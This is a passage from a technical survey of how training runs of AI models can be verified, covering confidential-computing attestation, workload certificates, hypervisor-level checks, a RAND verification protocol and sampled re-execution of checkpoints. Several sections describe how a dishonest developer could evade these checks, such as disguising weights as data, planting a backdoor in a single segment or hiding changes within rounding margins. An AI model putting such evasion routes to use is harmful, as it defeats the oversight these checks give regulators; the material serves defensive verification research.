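Here M is the collection of records that the job read, h(b) is the number for record b, and M_b is how many times the job read that record. After each multiplication, the program keeps only the remainder from dividing by a fixed 2,048-bit prime, so the result never exceeds 2,048 bits. Since h(a) × h(b) equals h(b) × h(a), the order in which the job reads the records doesn't affect the result, but the number of times it reads them does. By this formula, three full passes over the data give the cube of the value for one pass.

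If the guest hashed only the records, a hostile host could swap records 7 and 12 when the guest asked for them, and the product would be unchanged. So the guest joins each record to the index it requested before hashing, which makes a swap produce the wrong product. The multiset hash still doesn't show the order in which the program requested the records. That order depends on the training code and the random seed, so a Verifier who cares about it has to check the hashes of both.

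Measuring takes 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the job does with the record afterwards, so it takes a smaller share of the time when the rest of the work is slower. When Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the BookCorpus collection of novels, the GPU needed about 43 milliseconds per record. Reading the data from disk and measuring it lengthened the run from 401 to 425 minutes, and measurement took 5.61% of the total time. With the dataset in memory, measurement took 0.014% of the time, but the data occupied 2.74 gigabytes instead of 0.04.

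Fine-tuning does more work on each record, so measurement took a smaller share of the time: 1.40% for Llama-3.1-8B with the data on disk, and at most 2.27% across the three models tested. Preparing a dataset takes only about 4 milliseconds per record, and measurement accounted for 38% of the time. That overhead occurs once per dataset, however many models the developer then trains on it.

These figures compare a confidential virtual machine that takes measurements with one that doesn't. They exclude the overhead of the confidential virtual machine itself.

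### Signing the output together with the inputs

So far the evidence covers only the job's inputs. A developer could attest a harmless run, discard its weights and present weights from an undeclared run instead. To prevent this, the guest hashes the finished weights before they leave the enclave, and the CPU signs that hash together with the hashes of the inputs. This signed record of the job's inputs and output is called a workload certificate.

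In the example job, the guest hashes the trained LoRA parameters when the last step finishes. It then hashes this value together with the Verifier's nonce and the hash of the GPU's report, and puts the result in the 64-byte field of the CPU's report. The CPU's signature covers this field and R4, so nobody can attach the output of one run to the inputs of another. Anyone who later receives the trained parameters can hash them to check whether they match the certificate.

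PAL\*M puts the type of job, the nonce and all the input and output hashes into the 64-byte field instead of the run-time registers. For training from scratch, the inputs are the model's architecture, the training settings, the tokenizer and the dataset. For fine-tuning, they include the starting model and the method. Producing the signed evidence from both chips took about a second per job.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also analysed the exchange of messages with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches a formal description of a protocol for possible attacks. Tamarin confirmed their security goals against an attacker who controls the host and the network. However, they treated the virtual machine and its GPU as one unit and did not model a host that reassigns the GPU. The analysis also covers only their description of the protocol, so their Python code could still contain mistakes.

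The party that checks a training job does not have to be the one that requested it. A developer could train a model in March and give the certificate to a regulator in June. The regulator would not have chosen the nonce, so it could not use the nonce to date the run. This is less serious for a claim about where a model came from than for a claim about what a server is running now.

### Linking one certificate to the next

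A model usually passes through several jobs, and each job can have its own certificate. If the output hash in one certificate matches an input hash in another, the Verifier can follow the model from one job to the next. It might learn, for example, that a score came from a particular model and that the model was trained on a particular dataset.

*Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a set of slides by Asokan, who worked on both systems, shows how easily such a chain breaks. A developer might attest a property of the raw data, then clean the data, split it into tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and train on the result. The processed dataset's hash no longer matches the one in the first certificate. The chain also breaks if one job used an ordinary hash and another a multiset hash, because the two hashes of the same data look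 unrelated.

PAL\*M adds a certificate for each gap. The first certificate shows that a particular program turned the raw dataset into the processed one. For the second, a program in the enclave reads the dataset, calculates both kinds of hash and signs them together. This took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus.

A similar break can occur after training, because companies often quantize a model (round its weights to fewer bits) before they deploy it. The quantized model has a different hash from the one in the training certificate, so the company would need another certificate to connect them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the measurements for this step took up 4.81% of the time.

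### Proving a property without showing the configuration

A matching hash proves that the developer used a particular file, but regulators often have no particular file in mind. They may instead want to know that a job stayed below a limit on computation, that the developer left out a certain dataset or that the finished model passed a test, and the hash of the configuration file doesn't show any of these.

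The developer could hand over the file, but it may contain trade secrets. A checking program inside the enclave can examine it instead:

1. The regulator reads the source code of the checking program, builds the program and calculates the measurement it should have.
2. The developer runs the program in a TEE and gives it the secret configuration.
3. The program hashes the configuration, works out the answer and outputs only the hash and the answer.
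4. The CPU signs this output together with the checking program's own measurement.
5. The regulator compares the hash of the configuration with the one in the workload certificate.

The last step is easy to overlook. Without it, the developer could have the program examine a harmless configuration that no job ever used.

This kind of evidence is called property attestation. In Laminator, one checking program calculates the distribution of an attribute in a training set, such as the proportions of men and women. The Verifier receives those proportions and the dataset's hash, but none of the records. If a training certificate contains the same hash, the Verifier can conclude that the model was trained on data with those proportions.

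The Verifier also needs a list of the claims each program may make. Otherwise, a program approved for measuring accuracy could issue a statement about the make-up of the data. Duddu and colleagues match each enclave's measurement to a template of the statements it may sign. In their prototype, they wrote this list into the Verifier's software by hand, and they suggest that trusted organisations could issue signed versions of it.

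A limit on computation is fairly simple to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The model in the GPT-2 run had 124 million parameters and processed about 572,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, which gives roughly 4 × 10^17 operations, less than one 20-millionth of the threshold. A checking program could do the same calculation and reveal only that the job was under the limit. Counting the tokens during training would be safer than taking the number from the configuration file.

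Proving that a dataset was absent is harder. The program could hash every training record and compare the results with hashes of the forbidden records, but this would prove only that no exact copy was present. If a developer changed one character in each forbidden record, no hash would match, and the model could still learn from the material.

To test a finished model, the program loads it and the test questions, calculates the score, and signs the score together with the hashes of both. Chantasantitam and colleagues did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. The measurements took between 0.93% and 2.46% of the time when the questions were in memory, and up to 11.24% when they were on disk. Hardware can't verify the quality of a test or the origin of a dataset, so Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from organisations that the Verifier trusts.

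Hashing a configuration file may not keep it secret, because the file is short and many of its settings have only a few usual values. A Verifier who knew the layout could write out thousands of likely versions, hash each one and see which hash matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

A checking program proves only what its code checks. For example, Duddu and colleagues point out that attestation can confirm that the developer used a training method that protects the privacy of individual records, but the program may still implement the method wrongly.

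Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, can also show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, and they do not require anyone to trust the chip. Asokan estimates that they take about 15 minutes per training step. A training run can take many thousands of steps, so they are currently too slow for large models.

### What developers and researchers have built

Three research systems have attested training runs and published the time it took. The percentages in the table are not directly comparable because the systems use different baselines. Laminator and PAL\*M compare against a job that already runs in a TEE, so they count only the added measurements, while Graphcore's ITX compares against a chip with no protection.

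| System | Hardware | Training tests | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITX (Vaswani and colleagues) | One Graphcore accelerator on a development board | Three image classifiers | 3% for the largest model, 58% for the smallest, compared with an unprotected chip |
| Laminator (Duddu and colleagues) | Intel CPU with SGX, no GPU | Six classifiers, up to 14.7 million parameters | At most 0.32%, compared with a job already in a TEE |
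| PAL\*M (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Intel CPU with TDX and one H100 | GPT-2 from scratch, and fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion parameters | 0.014% to 5.61% for training and 0.10% to 2.27% for fine-tuning, compared with a job already in a TEE |

ITX is the oldest of the three. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of Graphcore's AI chip, the Intelligence Processing Unit, with built-in security hardware. The chip went into manufacture in 2020, and the security hardware took up less than 1% of it.

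Unlike the Nvidia design, ITX doesn't need a trusted CPU. A GPU carries out commands that software on the CPU sends it throughout the job, so the Verifier has to check that software too. For ITX, Graphcore's compiler plans the entire job in advance, including every data transfer, and produces one program for the chip. A job manifest contains the program's hash, and a security chip on the board signs a measurement of the manifest. The model's developer and the data's owners check this evidence before they release their decryption keys.

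The signed evidence also identifies which party supplies each stream of data, but Vaswani and colleagues do not list a hash of the data among its contents. They trust each supplier to provide the right records. That suits hospitals training a model together, but a regulator checking a developer's own dataset would need the hash.

The tests used ResNet image classifiers and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures. Training time rose by 3% for the largest model, from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds, and by 58% for the smallest. The overhead of below 5% given in the paper's summary therefore holds only for the largest model. Setting up and closing down the protected mode took nearly all of the extra time, and encryption during the run accounted for only 4% of it. The setup would be a very small share of a training run that lasts for weeks. The prototype worked with only one chip, and it did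 not yet hash the program after decrypting it, so it did not compare the program with the manifest.

Laminator works on any server with SGX, and its enclave can run ordinary Python programs. The enclave's launch measurement covers the Python code and libraries, and Laminator hashes the data and settings when they load. The tests used census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Measurement and signing added about an eighth of a second to the longest run, which took 59 hours. They took up the largest share of the time, 0.32%, in a job that lasted 11 seconds.

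These percentages leave out the time it takes to start the enclave. An early version of the paper, *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), reports an experiment in which starting the enclave took 36.5 seconds, training a small image classifier took 514 seconds, and producing the proof took about 5 milliseconds.

Laminator and PAL\*M can also attest a model's individual answers, but the added time is large relative to the short time each answer takes. One of Laminator's smallest models took less than a millisecond to answer, and attestation added about 30 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues reduced the added time to 0.9 milliseconds by creating a signing key inside the enclave, attesting that key once and signing each answer with it.

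AICert was meant for training, but its TPM does not shield a running job from the host, which is one reason its designers had to trust the cloud provider. Attestable Audits covers only the testing of a finished model, so its record contains nothing about how the developer made that model.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, the company behind AICert, as developing credible records of how a model was trained. They place both among approaches that run checking software on the CPUs that manage the AI chips and use TEEs to show that the software is genuine. They consider software the quickest kind of change to deploy, but say it can be no more secure than the hardware that data centres already have.

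### How ready the technology is

In a paper published in April 2026, Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms that governments might use to oversee AI. The four ratings run from "currently deployable" to "speculative". TEEs that attest AI workloads get the second-lowest rating, "requires R&D", for what Ansari calls governance-grade deployment on AI accelerators. This rating means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototypes. Where sources disagreed, Ansari adopted the more cautious view.

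For a job on one GPU, that definition looks too pessimistic, because Chantasantitam and colleagues had described a working prototype, PAL\*M, on commercially available chips three months earlier. The rating is easier to defend for the runs that governments care about most, which use hundreds or thousands of accelerators. Ansari, citing an older report by Petrie and colleagues, writes that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs on more than one GPU. Newer GPUs may have made this out of date, but PAL\*M has only been tested on one GPU.

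PAL\*M's method of hashing datasets should carry over to larger jobs. If each machine trains on its own share of the data, the Verifier can multiply the machines' multiset hashes together to get the hash of the whole dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave two harder problems to future work: how the Verifier should check many certificates at once, and what happens when some of the machines are corrupt.

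## Checking and restricting jobs from the hypervisor and system software

PAL\*M and Laminator measure a job with software that shares an enclave with the training program. If the training program took control of the enclave's software, it could falsify the measurements, so an auditor also has to read the training code. A checking layer beneath the training program would avoid much of this work. It could hash files, watch the job's memory and stop the job, and the training program couldn't switch it off. An auditor would have to re-examine this layer only when it changed, however often the developer rewrote the training code.

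### What the host can see of a confidential job

A TEE keeps the host's hypervisor, the obvious place for such a layer, out of the guest, so the hypervisor has access only to coarse information about a confidential job. Ansari lists what cloud providers already record for billing and fraud detection: the hardware configuration, the chip-hours, the layout of the GPU network, the power draw and the network traffic. For the example job, the provider would know that one H100 was busy for about four and a half hours, but not the learning rate or the dataset.

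The provider could guess what kind of job it was. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on this sort of record recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Some of the signals the classifiers used, such as how busy the GPU's cores are, come from inside the server, and the GPU's confidential mode may hide those from the host. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a developer who disguises training as other work.

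The host also handles the guest's disk and network traffic. On Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, this traffic passes through unencrypted memory that the guest shares with the host, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing VMs*. If the guest encrypts its files and messages first, the host can see only their size and timing.

The checking layer can run where the host can't alter it and be measured like any other software, so that the Verifier can confirm which layer was beneath the job. This avoids the problems with asking the Prover to turn confidential mode off so that the hypervisor can read everything. Turning it off would expose the weights and data to whoever runs the host, and they could also alter what the hypervisor reported.

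### Three places for a trusted layer

Confidential virtual machines can already contain a layer of this kind, called a paravisor. Oo's *OpenHCL* describes a paravisor as firmware that runs inside the guest with more privilege than the guest's operating system. It is usually used for compatibility. It emulates devices, manages interrupts and provides a virtual TPM, so that Windows and older versions of Linux can run in a confidential virtual machine without handling all of its complications themselves. A service module is similar but smaller, and provides services such as the virtual TPM to an operating system that can handle the rest.

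AMD's processors support the paravisor with virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), which divide a single confidential virtual machine into levels of privilege, with level 0 the most privileged. On Hyper-V, the paravisor runs at level 0 and the guest's operating system runs at level 2, where it has to call the paravisor for certain operations. The stronger design for a virtual TPM on AMD hardware relies on this separation.

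Intel instead nests virtual machines, using a feature called TD partitioning. (TD stands for trust domain, Intel's name for a confidential virtual machine.) The paravisor runs in the outer virtual machine, called L1, and the guest's operating system runs in an inner one, called L2.

On both makes of processor, the paravisor starts first and sets up the guest's memory, so the launch measurement can cover it. The Verifier needs to recognise the exact version of the paravisor. According to the Linux kernel documentation, there is no standard list of what a paravisor does and no standard way for the guest to query this, so the Verifier can learn little from the presence of a paravisor alone.

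Some existing functions of paravisors would help with inspecting training, although paravisors were not built for it. On Hyper-V, most of the guest's requests to the hypervisor reach the paravisor first. The guest also calls the paravisor to make private memory readable by the host. With extra code, the paravisor could log or refuse these requests. Following the work on the GPU would be harder, because the driver in the guest encrypts what it sends there. The paravisor would have to read the data before the driver encrypted it, or take over the driver's role.

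The developer would have to accept this arrangement too. A paravisor that can read the job's memory can also read the weights, and the Linux kernel documentation states that the guest must trust it. Both the Verifier and the developer would therefore want to examine its code to check that it records accurately and leaks nothing.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps the trusted layer in the host but tries to remove administrators' access to it. Its Nitro System moves storage, networking and much of the work of running virtual machines onto dedicated hardware, which leaves a small hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* states that even the company's most privileged operators can use only authenticated, audited interfaces that do not reach customers' workloads. Saidi is an AWS vice president, but he adds that outside firms such as NCC Group have validated the design. According to AWS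 (2026), customers have been able to check since 2025 that an instance (a rented virtual machine) runs trusted software.

The Nitro Isolation Engine is a newer component beneath the rest of the hypervisor. It handles all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices, which the other parts of the hypervisor can reach only through its narrow interface. According to its announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine controls the stage-two translation tables, which determine what physical memory each virtual machine can reach.

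| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the trusted layer runs | Privilege level 0 inside the confidential virtual machine | Outer virtual machine (L1) | The host, beneath every virtual machine |
| Where the guest's operating system runs | Privilege level 2, on Hyper-V | Nested virtual machine (L2) | An ordinary virtual machine |
| Whose hardware the Verifier must trust | AMD's | Intel's | AWS's |

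AWS designed Nitro to stop anyone from reading a customer's job, so Nitro would need a new component with access to the job before it could report on training. The Verifier would also have to trust AWS for the hardware, the hypervisor and the building. A regulator might accept that when checking a developer that rents from AWS, but a rival state probably would not, because AWS is an American company. This approach also would not work for checking a developer that owns its data centres.

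### A protocol for checking what a job declares

A trusted layer with access to a job still needs specific checks to run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, describes the most developed set. It covers the case of states checking each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Its checks run in the system software, meaning the firmware and operating system of the chips and CPUs, but a hypervisor or paravisor could run similar checks.

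The protocol depends on secure boot, which makes a chip refuse any system software that lacks an approved signature. Measurement alone would record the hash of unapproved software but not stop it from starting. The chip's vendor normally approves the software. If the Verifier distrusts the vendor, Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's key and transferring the authority to the Verifier. Many chips let their owner switch secure boot off. A firmware update could probably remove that option, but vendors who tried this left flaws that attackers could exploit.

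With approved system software in place, the protocol has four steps:

1. The Prover loads the job with a declaration in a fixed format. It states whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and any user data. The code needs no separate declaration, because the Prover has to load it anyway.
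2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with the data in use while the job runs.
3. It checks whether the declared model, data and code satisfy the agreed rule, for example by running a safety test on the model.
4. It signs a certificate of what it found, and further measures stop the Prover from hiding certificates it doesn't like.

The second step is the difficult one, because the system software has to examine what happens inside the cluster as well as what enters and leaves it. If it simply treated whatever enters as training data and whatever leaves as the trained model, a dishonest Prover could hide forbidden weights in output that looks like something else. The Prover could also generate training data inside the cluster, so that no data had to enter.

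It could look for patterns that training normally produces. When many chips train one model, they regularly combine their results in an operation called an all-reduce, which Baker and colleagues expect to involve the real weights. The example job has only one GPU, so this clue wouldn't be available.

Another check concerns the structure of the code. Nearly all training adjusts the weights by gradient descent: it calculates how the error would change with each weight (the gradient) and moves the weights so as to reduce the error. Baker and colleagues write the required structure as two equations:

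`W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, ..., g_i)`

`g_i = gradient of L(f_(W_i)(X_i)) with respect to W`

W_i stands for the weights at step i, X_i for the batch of data, f for the model and L for the function that measures its error. The update rule u receives only the gradients, never the data, so the Prover can't hide finished weights in the "training data" and have u copy them directly into place. The Prover would have to supply the model, the gradient calculation and the update rule as separate functions, and the Verifier would run each one in isolation. The Verifier could also replace the Prover's gradient calculation with one known to be correct. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting u to about 10,000 characters of Python, which leaves less room to hide anything there. The checks could then concentrate on f and L, where the Prover still has the most freedom.

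Real training code doesn't fit this form perfectly. AdamW, a very common method, also shrinks the weights directly at every step, and the first equation has no term for that. Baker and colleagues call their version slightly simplified, and adding the missing term would be easy. A more practical concern is that developers merge and rearrange functions to make them run faster, so the Prover may have to submit one version for checking and another for running. The Verifier would then have to confirm that the two give similar results.

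Baker and colleagues offer three ways to carry out the checks. The system software can run them while the job runs. The Verifier can run its own program in an enclave, as in property attestation, and keep some of the tests secret. Or the system software can sign a log, which is tested later in an enclave or on a small cluster that both sides guard. The last option keeps the permanent layer simplest, since it only has to record, but someone has to store and protect the log.

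The protocol's outline is sound, but none of these options provides its central step, which is recognising the weights and data when the Prover is trying to disguise them. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has a reliable method for verifying the code and locating the model and data despite obfuscation, even if the system software is trustworthy and can read the memory and the programs running on the GPU. They list this as an open problem and found that problems like it had received little or no work by early 2025.

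GPUs also run non-AI work such as physics simulations, and a Prover could falsely describe a training run as such work. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to other chips, writing a separate protocol for it, letting the Verifier inspect it if it isn't sensitive, or classifying it by its code or data movement, though a Prover could disguise a training run to fool the classification.

### Launch policies

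A trusted layer that can't work out what unfamiliar code does can refuse to run it. It can do this with a launch policy, a set of conditions that a job must meet before the layer will start it. This requires a much simpler judgement than the RAND protocol does, because the layer can compare a program's hash with a list without understanding the program.

For the example job, the layer would hash the container image and start it only if the hash was on the approved list. It would also block remote shells, since an administrator could use one to log in and replace the training script after the check. It would have to keep the arguments and environment variables fixed too, because an argument might point the approved script to another configuration file, and many programs read environment variables as settings.

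The policy also has to cover devices. An extra disk could bring in undeclared records, and an extra network card could carry work to another machine. Linux already enforces a similar rule in confidential virtual machines on Hyper-V, though for a different reason. It rejects virtual devices whose drivers have not been hardened against a malicious host.

The launch measurement has to include the policy, or the host could substitute a looser one. If the measured policy permits ten images, the Verifier can tell from a valid report that the guest could have started only those ten, and the log shows which of them it did start.

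This works only if the approved images are restrictive. An image that contains a general Python interpreter and runs any script on the disk would satisfy the policy while allowing almost any job. AICert avoided this by supporting fine-tuning only inside a predefined container, as Vandendriessche and colleagues describe. A list of approved programs would seriously constrain a leading developer that invents new training methods, and each new program would have to wait for review.

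### AIBoMGen's locked pipeline

AIBoMGen, the neutral platform that Vandendriessche and colleagues built, tightly restricts training jobs without using a TEE. A worker machine trains each model in a container that has no administrator rights and cannot modify its own file system. The platform's interface gives users no remote shell and doesn't let them supply their own training scripts. Vandendriessche and colleagues consider these limits essential, because a user who could run code on the worker could falsify the record.

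Even a locked interface may let code in by accident. A model file in the Keras format can contain a "Lambda layer", which runs code written by the file's author when somebody loads the model. AIBoMGen uses a safe loading mode to prevent this, but Vandendriessche and colleagues warn that an attacker might bypass it. They recommend checking whether the current version of TensorFlow still allows custom code in model files, and they also suggest using a safer file format.

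The record took about 0.4 seconds to produce, however long the training lasted. That was 3% of the total time for a 13.5-second job with 5 passes over the data, and less than 0.2% for a 231-second job with 100 passes. The tests ran on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, so we can infer little from them about how long it would take to hash the data and weights of a very large run.

The platform's operator is the root of trust here and signs every record with the same private key, so anyone who obtained that key could produce a convincing record of a job that never ran. Vandendriessche and colleagues propose keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys. This would make the key harder to steal but wouldn't stop a dishonest operator from using it to sign false records.

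The operator could also change the platform's own software. The records do not yet include hashes of the worker's code or the interface's code, and Vandendriessche and colleagues leave adding them as a future improvement. These hashes would not help much if the operator's software calculated them. The platform's security also depends on the container, since a user who escaped from it could interfere with the worker.

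They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a service like this. A domestic regulator might find that acceptable, but developers would have to hand over their models and data. They also plan for a version in which the worker runs inside a TEE. The developer and the Verifier could then each check the platform's software, and measured code would enforce the locked pipeline as a launch policy.

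### Whether the trusted layer can be small enough to check

These proposals all depend on someone being able to examine the trusted layer and be confident that it works. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this looks daunting for an operating system. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers found over 1,000 security vulnerabilities in it within a few years, despite decades of scrutiny.

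They are more hopeful about hypervisors, some of which they estimate at tens of thousands of lines of code. In their 18 interviews, one security expert was confident that a hypervisor of this kind, such as KVM, would be suitable even for high-stakes uses, at least after extensive auditing. But that judgement concerns isolating virtual machines, which is a narrower task than checking what a training job does.

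KVM is also a poor example of a small hypervisor. It is part of the Linux kernel and runs with the kernel's privileges, so a serious flaw elsewhere in the kernel can expose the virtual machines. An audit of KVM's own code alone would miss most of its trusted computing base. For Arm processors, researchers have reorganised KVM so that a formally verified core of a few thousand lines enforces the isolation and the rest of Linux no longer has to be trusted. The expert's confidence seems reasonable for a version like that, but not for the KVM in an ordinary Linux installation.

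Paravisors can have the same problem. Microsoft's paravisor, OpenHCL, also uses a Linux kernel, with programs written in Rust running on top, although Microsoft leaves out many parts of Linux that a paravisor doesn't need. Baker and colleagues similarly say that a specialised operating system for verification could omit many drivers and the graphical interface. Windows Report's *Introducing OpenHCL* says that OpenHCL ran on more than 1.5 million virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud in a single month, so the approach is practical at a large scale.

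Formal verification offers stronger evidence than an audit. It proves mathematically that code meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Verifying its 9,000 lines of code took about ten person-years. The seL4 project says that its proofs cover the binary code, so they don't rely on the compiler translating the source correctly.

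AWS has now applied the method to a commercial cloud. The Isolation Engine has around 260,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs, according to its announcement. Saidi says the proofs establish that the engine keeps each virtual machine's data confidential and intact, behaves as specified, and has no runtime or memory errors. The proofs cover starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and AWS intends to extend them to other parts of the engine. They assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly. When Saidi announced the engine's general release, it was available only on servers with AWS's own Graviton5 processor. Outsiders must rely on the company's statement until third parties can inspect the source code and proofs, which AWS plans to allow.

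These proofs concern isolation, so a layer that also checked training would need more code and a new specification. Hashing files and comparing them with a list might add little to either, but recognising weights in the memory of an unfamiliar job would add a lot, and nobody can prove such code correct without an exact definition of a disguised model. A sensible design would use a small verified core to protect a separate checking program from the job. The core could guarantee that the job never altered the checker, but auditors would still have to decide whether the checker's results were correct.

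## Checking training from outside the enclave

Attested enclaves and trusted system software both produce their evidence on the machine that ran the job, so a Prover that breaks the chip's protections may be able to alter the job and sign a report that hides the change. Supporters of outside checks therefore want the evidence to come from separate hardware, a repeat of part of the computation, or a mathematical proof, so that a dishonest Prover would have to defeat two unrelated systems. Baker and colleagues add that data centres could attach some outside devices to the chips they already have, whereas they might have to replace chips whose built-in security is too weak.

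### Re-execution between checkpoints

A training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and of the running averages that the update rule uses. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the next batches of data and the settings can rerun training from there and check whether it produces the next checkpoint.

Yonadav Shavit proposed an inspection system based on this in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each AI chip would occasionally record a hash of the weights in its memory, and the Prover would keep the checkpoints, data and settings of every large run. Inspectors would read the hashes from a sample of chips, ask the Prover which declared run each hash came from, and repeat parts of that run. The chips would still have to record the hashes correctly, but inspectors would not rely on them to identify the run.

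The Prover has to hand over the hashes of all its checkpoints before the Verifier chooses which segments (the training between two checkpoints) to repeat. A Prover that knew the choice in advance could run those segments honestly and falsify the others.

Repeating every segment would cost about as much as the original run, so the Verifier takes a random sample. If a share f of the segments is false and the Verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

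`P = 1 - (1 - f)^n`

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically certain | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 3% | About 30,000 |

The formula assumes that the run has far more segments than the Verifier checks. If a run has 10,000 segments and one is false, the Verifier must rerun 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of catching the false one.

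Sampling therefore works well against cheating that affects much of the run. A Prover that skips half the training has to falsify about half the segments. But if a Prover edits the weights once to plant a backdoor, then trains honestly from the edited weights, only one segment would fail to match when rerun.

### AFTUNE

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a working system based on re-execution. It serves a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights the company keeps secret. The company trains on ordinary GPUs without a TEE. Later, a CPU enclave on the company's side reruns the parts the customer picks and reports to the customer only whether the results match.

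Running the whole job in a CPU enclave would be far too slow. Training a small image model that way took Jin and colleagues 211 seconds instead of 7. Larger models also need more memory than the enclave has, so AFTUNE divides the run by layers as well as by steps. One block might cover 4 layers over 8 training steps.

During each step, data passes forward through the layers as activations (the layers' outputs), and gradients pass back. The company saves the activations and gradients at the edges of each block, and the weights at its start and end, then sends hashes of these values to the customer. To check a block, the enclave confirms that the saved values match the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results. One block's output is the next block's input, so neighbouring blocks share a hash. This stops the company from inventing blocks that are internally consistent but do not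 fit together.

AFTUNE lengthened training by 18% to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B and by 11% to 28% for Qwen3-14B. The delay was smaller with larger blocks, and hashing usually caused most of it. The enclave took 21 to 76 seconds to recompute one block of the Llama model.

Storage may be a bigger obstacle. The Llama model's saved states took up 131 to 201 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. A single pass over the 52,000 records in alpaca-cleaned would need roughly 3 to 5 terabytes if the examples were similar in length. These figures are for training all the weights, not for LoRA.

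Jin and colleagues also calculated how often the checks would catch different kinds of cheating on the Llama model. If the company skipped a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks would reveal it 87.3% of the time. If it poisoned 10% of the training examples, checking 20% of the blocks would reveal it only 35.9% of the time, because the altered data enters through the first layers' blocks. A customer who suspects poisoning can catch it much more often by checking only those blocks. A company that changed 10% of the parameters at a single step might alter just one block, and checking half of all the blocks would catch it only half the time.

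AFTUNE assumes that the customer supplied the data and settings and therefore knows what job should have run. A regulator would have to start from the developer's own declaration and, as with attestation, have someone examine the declared data and code.

AFTUNE also depends on the CPU enclave that does the rerunning, so a flaw in that enclave would defeat it. Two states might prefer the small, jointly guarded cluster that Baker and colleagues suggest for testing logs, though they list building such clusters as remaining work.

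### Why two honest runs can differ

A rerun on different hardware rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which they finish can vary between runs.

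The Verifier can allow for rounding differences by accepting small mismatches, as AFTUNE does, but a dishonest Prover might hide changes within that margin. Jin and colleagues tested this with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. The weight changes needed to plant a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. But when they checked a finished model's answers, harmful changes to the activations were about as small as ordinary rounding errors in many configurations, so they recommend at least 32-bit numbers for that use.

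The alternative is to force the GPUs to add in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. Their tests split the weights among the GPUs for storage. Large runs often also split the arithmetic within each layer, so the GPUs have to add up their partial results. For large transfers of this kind, the only repeatable settings they found cut communication speed by 64% or 89%. They propose writing special software to avoid this slowdown.

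Hardware faults can occur even with fixed ordering. Chips occasionally produce a wrong bit without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would happen 100 to 1,000 times while training a 405-billion-parameter model. A Prover caught with a mismatch could blame such a fault, and the researchers list distinguishing faults from cheating as an unsolved problem.

### A CPU enclave that checks an untrusted GPU

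AFTUNE has to store intermediate states because it checks the run afterwards. The system that Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* checks training as it happens, and it works with GPUs that have no TEE, such as Nvidia's A100 and V100. DP stands for differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model.

At each step of private training, the program computes a gradient for each record, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, averages them and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, which gives a company a reason to leave it out and claim otherwise. In this design, the CPU enclave holds the official copy of the weights and controls the noise, while the GPU does the heavy arithmetic:

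1. The GPU computes and shortens the gradients, and sends their average to the enclave.
2. The enclave rejects the average if it is longer than the fixed limit, which no honest average can be.
3. The enclave secretly decides whether to recompute the average itself, with a 10% chance at each step.
4. The enclave reveals the random seed for the noise, and both sides use it to update their copies of the weights.

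The GPU sends its result before it receives the noise and before the enclave decides whether to check that result, so it cannot adjust the result based on either. Training continues while the enclave runs its queued checks. The enclave issues a certificate only after every check passes, and it releases its own copy of the weights, so the company cannot substitute another model at the end.

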